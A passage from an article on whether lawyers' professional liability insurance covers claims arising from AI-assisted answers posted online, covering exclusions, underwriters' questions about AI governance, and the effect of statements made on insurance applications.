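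Crawford also answers that insurers would have little reason to write AI exclusions if their existing policies did not already cover AI claims. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because an insurer may add an exclusion just to avoid an argument. The rule that courts read exclusions narrowly also helps the policyholder less here, since the dispute is about the definition of what the policy covers, and the policyholder usually has to prove that a claim fits that definition.

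The lawyer probably has the better case if they chose to post a tailored answer under their own name. The insurer's case is stronger if an AI agent answered the question and the lawyer never saw the answer. Bassingthwaighte warns that an insurer could treat unsupervised AI advice to the public as the unauthorized practice of law, which LPL policies typically exclude. None of these commentators cites a court decision on the "no professional service" argument. According to Insurance Journal, there was also no leading case on the AI exclusions as of July 2026.

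Bassingthwaighte also thinks a deliberate decision to trust unchecked output might trigger the exclusion for intentional acts. That would be hard to argue under the two specimen policies, which both exclude "deliberately wrongful" acts, because a lawyer who chose not to check an answer did not necessarily mean to give a wrong one. National Union's exclusion also applies only after a judgment, another final decision or the lawyer's written admission. An insurer would have a stronger case if the lawyer had knowingly made a false statement about AI to Avvo, but it would still have to connect that dishonesty to the asker's claim over the deadline.

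### What insurers ask about AI

Garczynski told Snape that many underwriters now ask law firms supplemental questions about AI, even where the standard application does not yet cover it. The underwriters want evidence that firms understand the risks and have suitable governance, training and controls. In Burke's experience, the question can be as simple as "How are you utilizing AI?" and is still largely a formality. Burke expects that within 12 to 18 months, firms without documented procedures will no longer get the best terms.

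Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* advises businesses in general to prepare for questions about approved uses, human review and oversight of vendors. 8am's survey found a lack of AI training, which suggests that many small firms would have little to show. A solo practitioner could usefully start by writing and following a short rule that no AI-assisted answer goes online until the lawyer has checked every deadline against a current source.

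A lawyer's answers on the insurance application still matter after the policy begins. The Bar Plan makes the application part of the policy, and National Union issues coverage "in reliance upon" the applicant's statements. If a lawyer states that a person verifies all AI output and then posts unread drafts, the insurer may argue that it agreed to cover a different risk. State law determines whether a false answer lets the insurer deny coverage, and the result often depends on whether the answer was important to the insurer's decision to issue the policy.

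A lawyer who uses a chatbot only for forum answers may think of them as marketing and mistakenly report no use of AI in legal work. It is safer to mention the forum answers on the insurance application and ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether it treats them as professional services.
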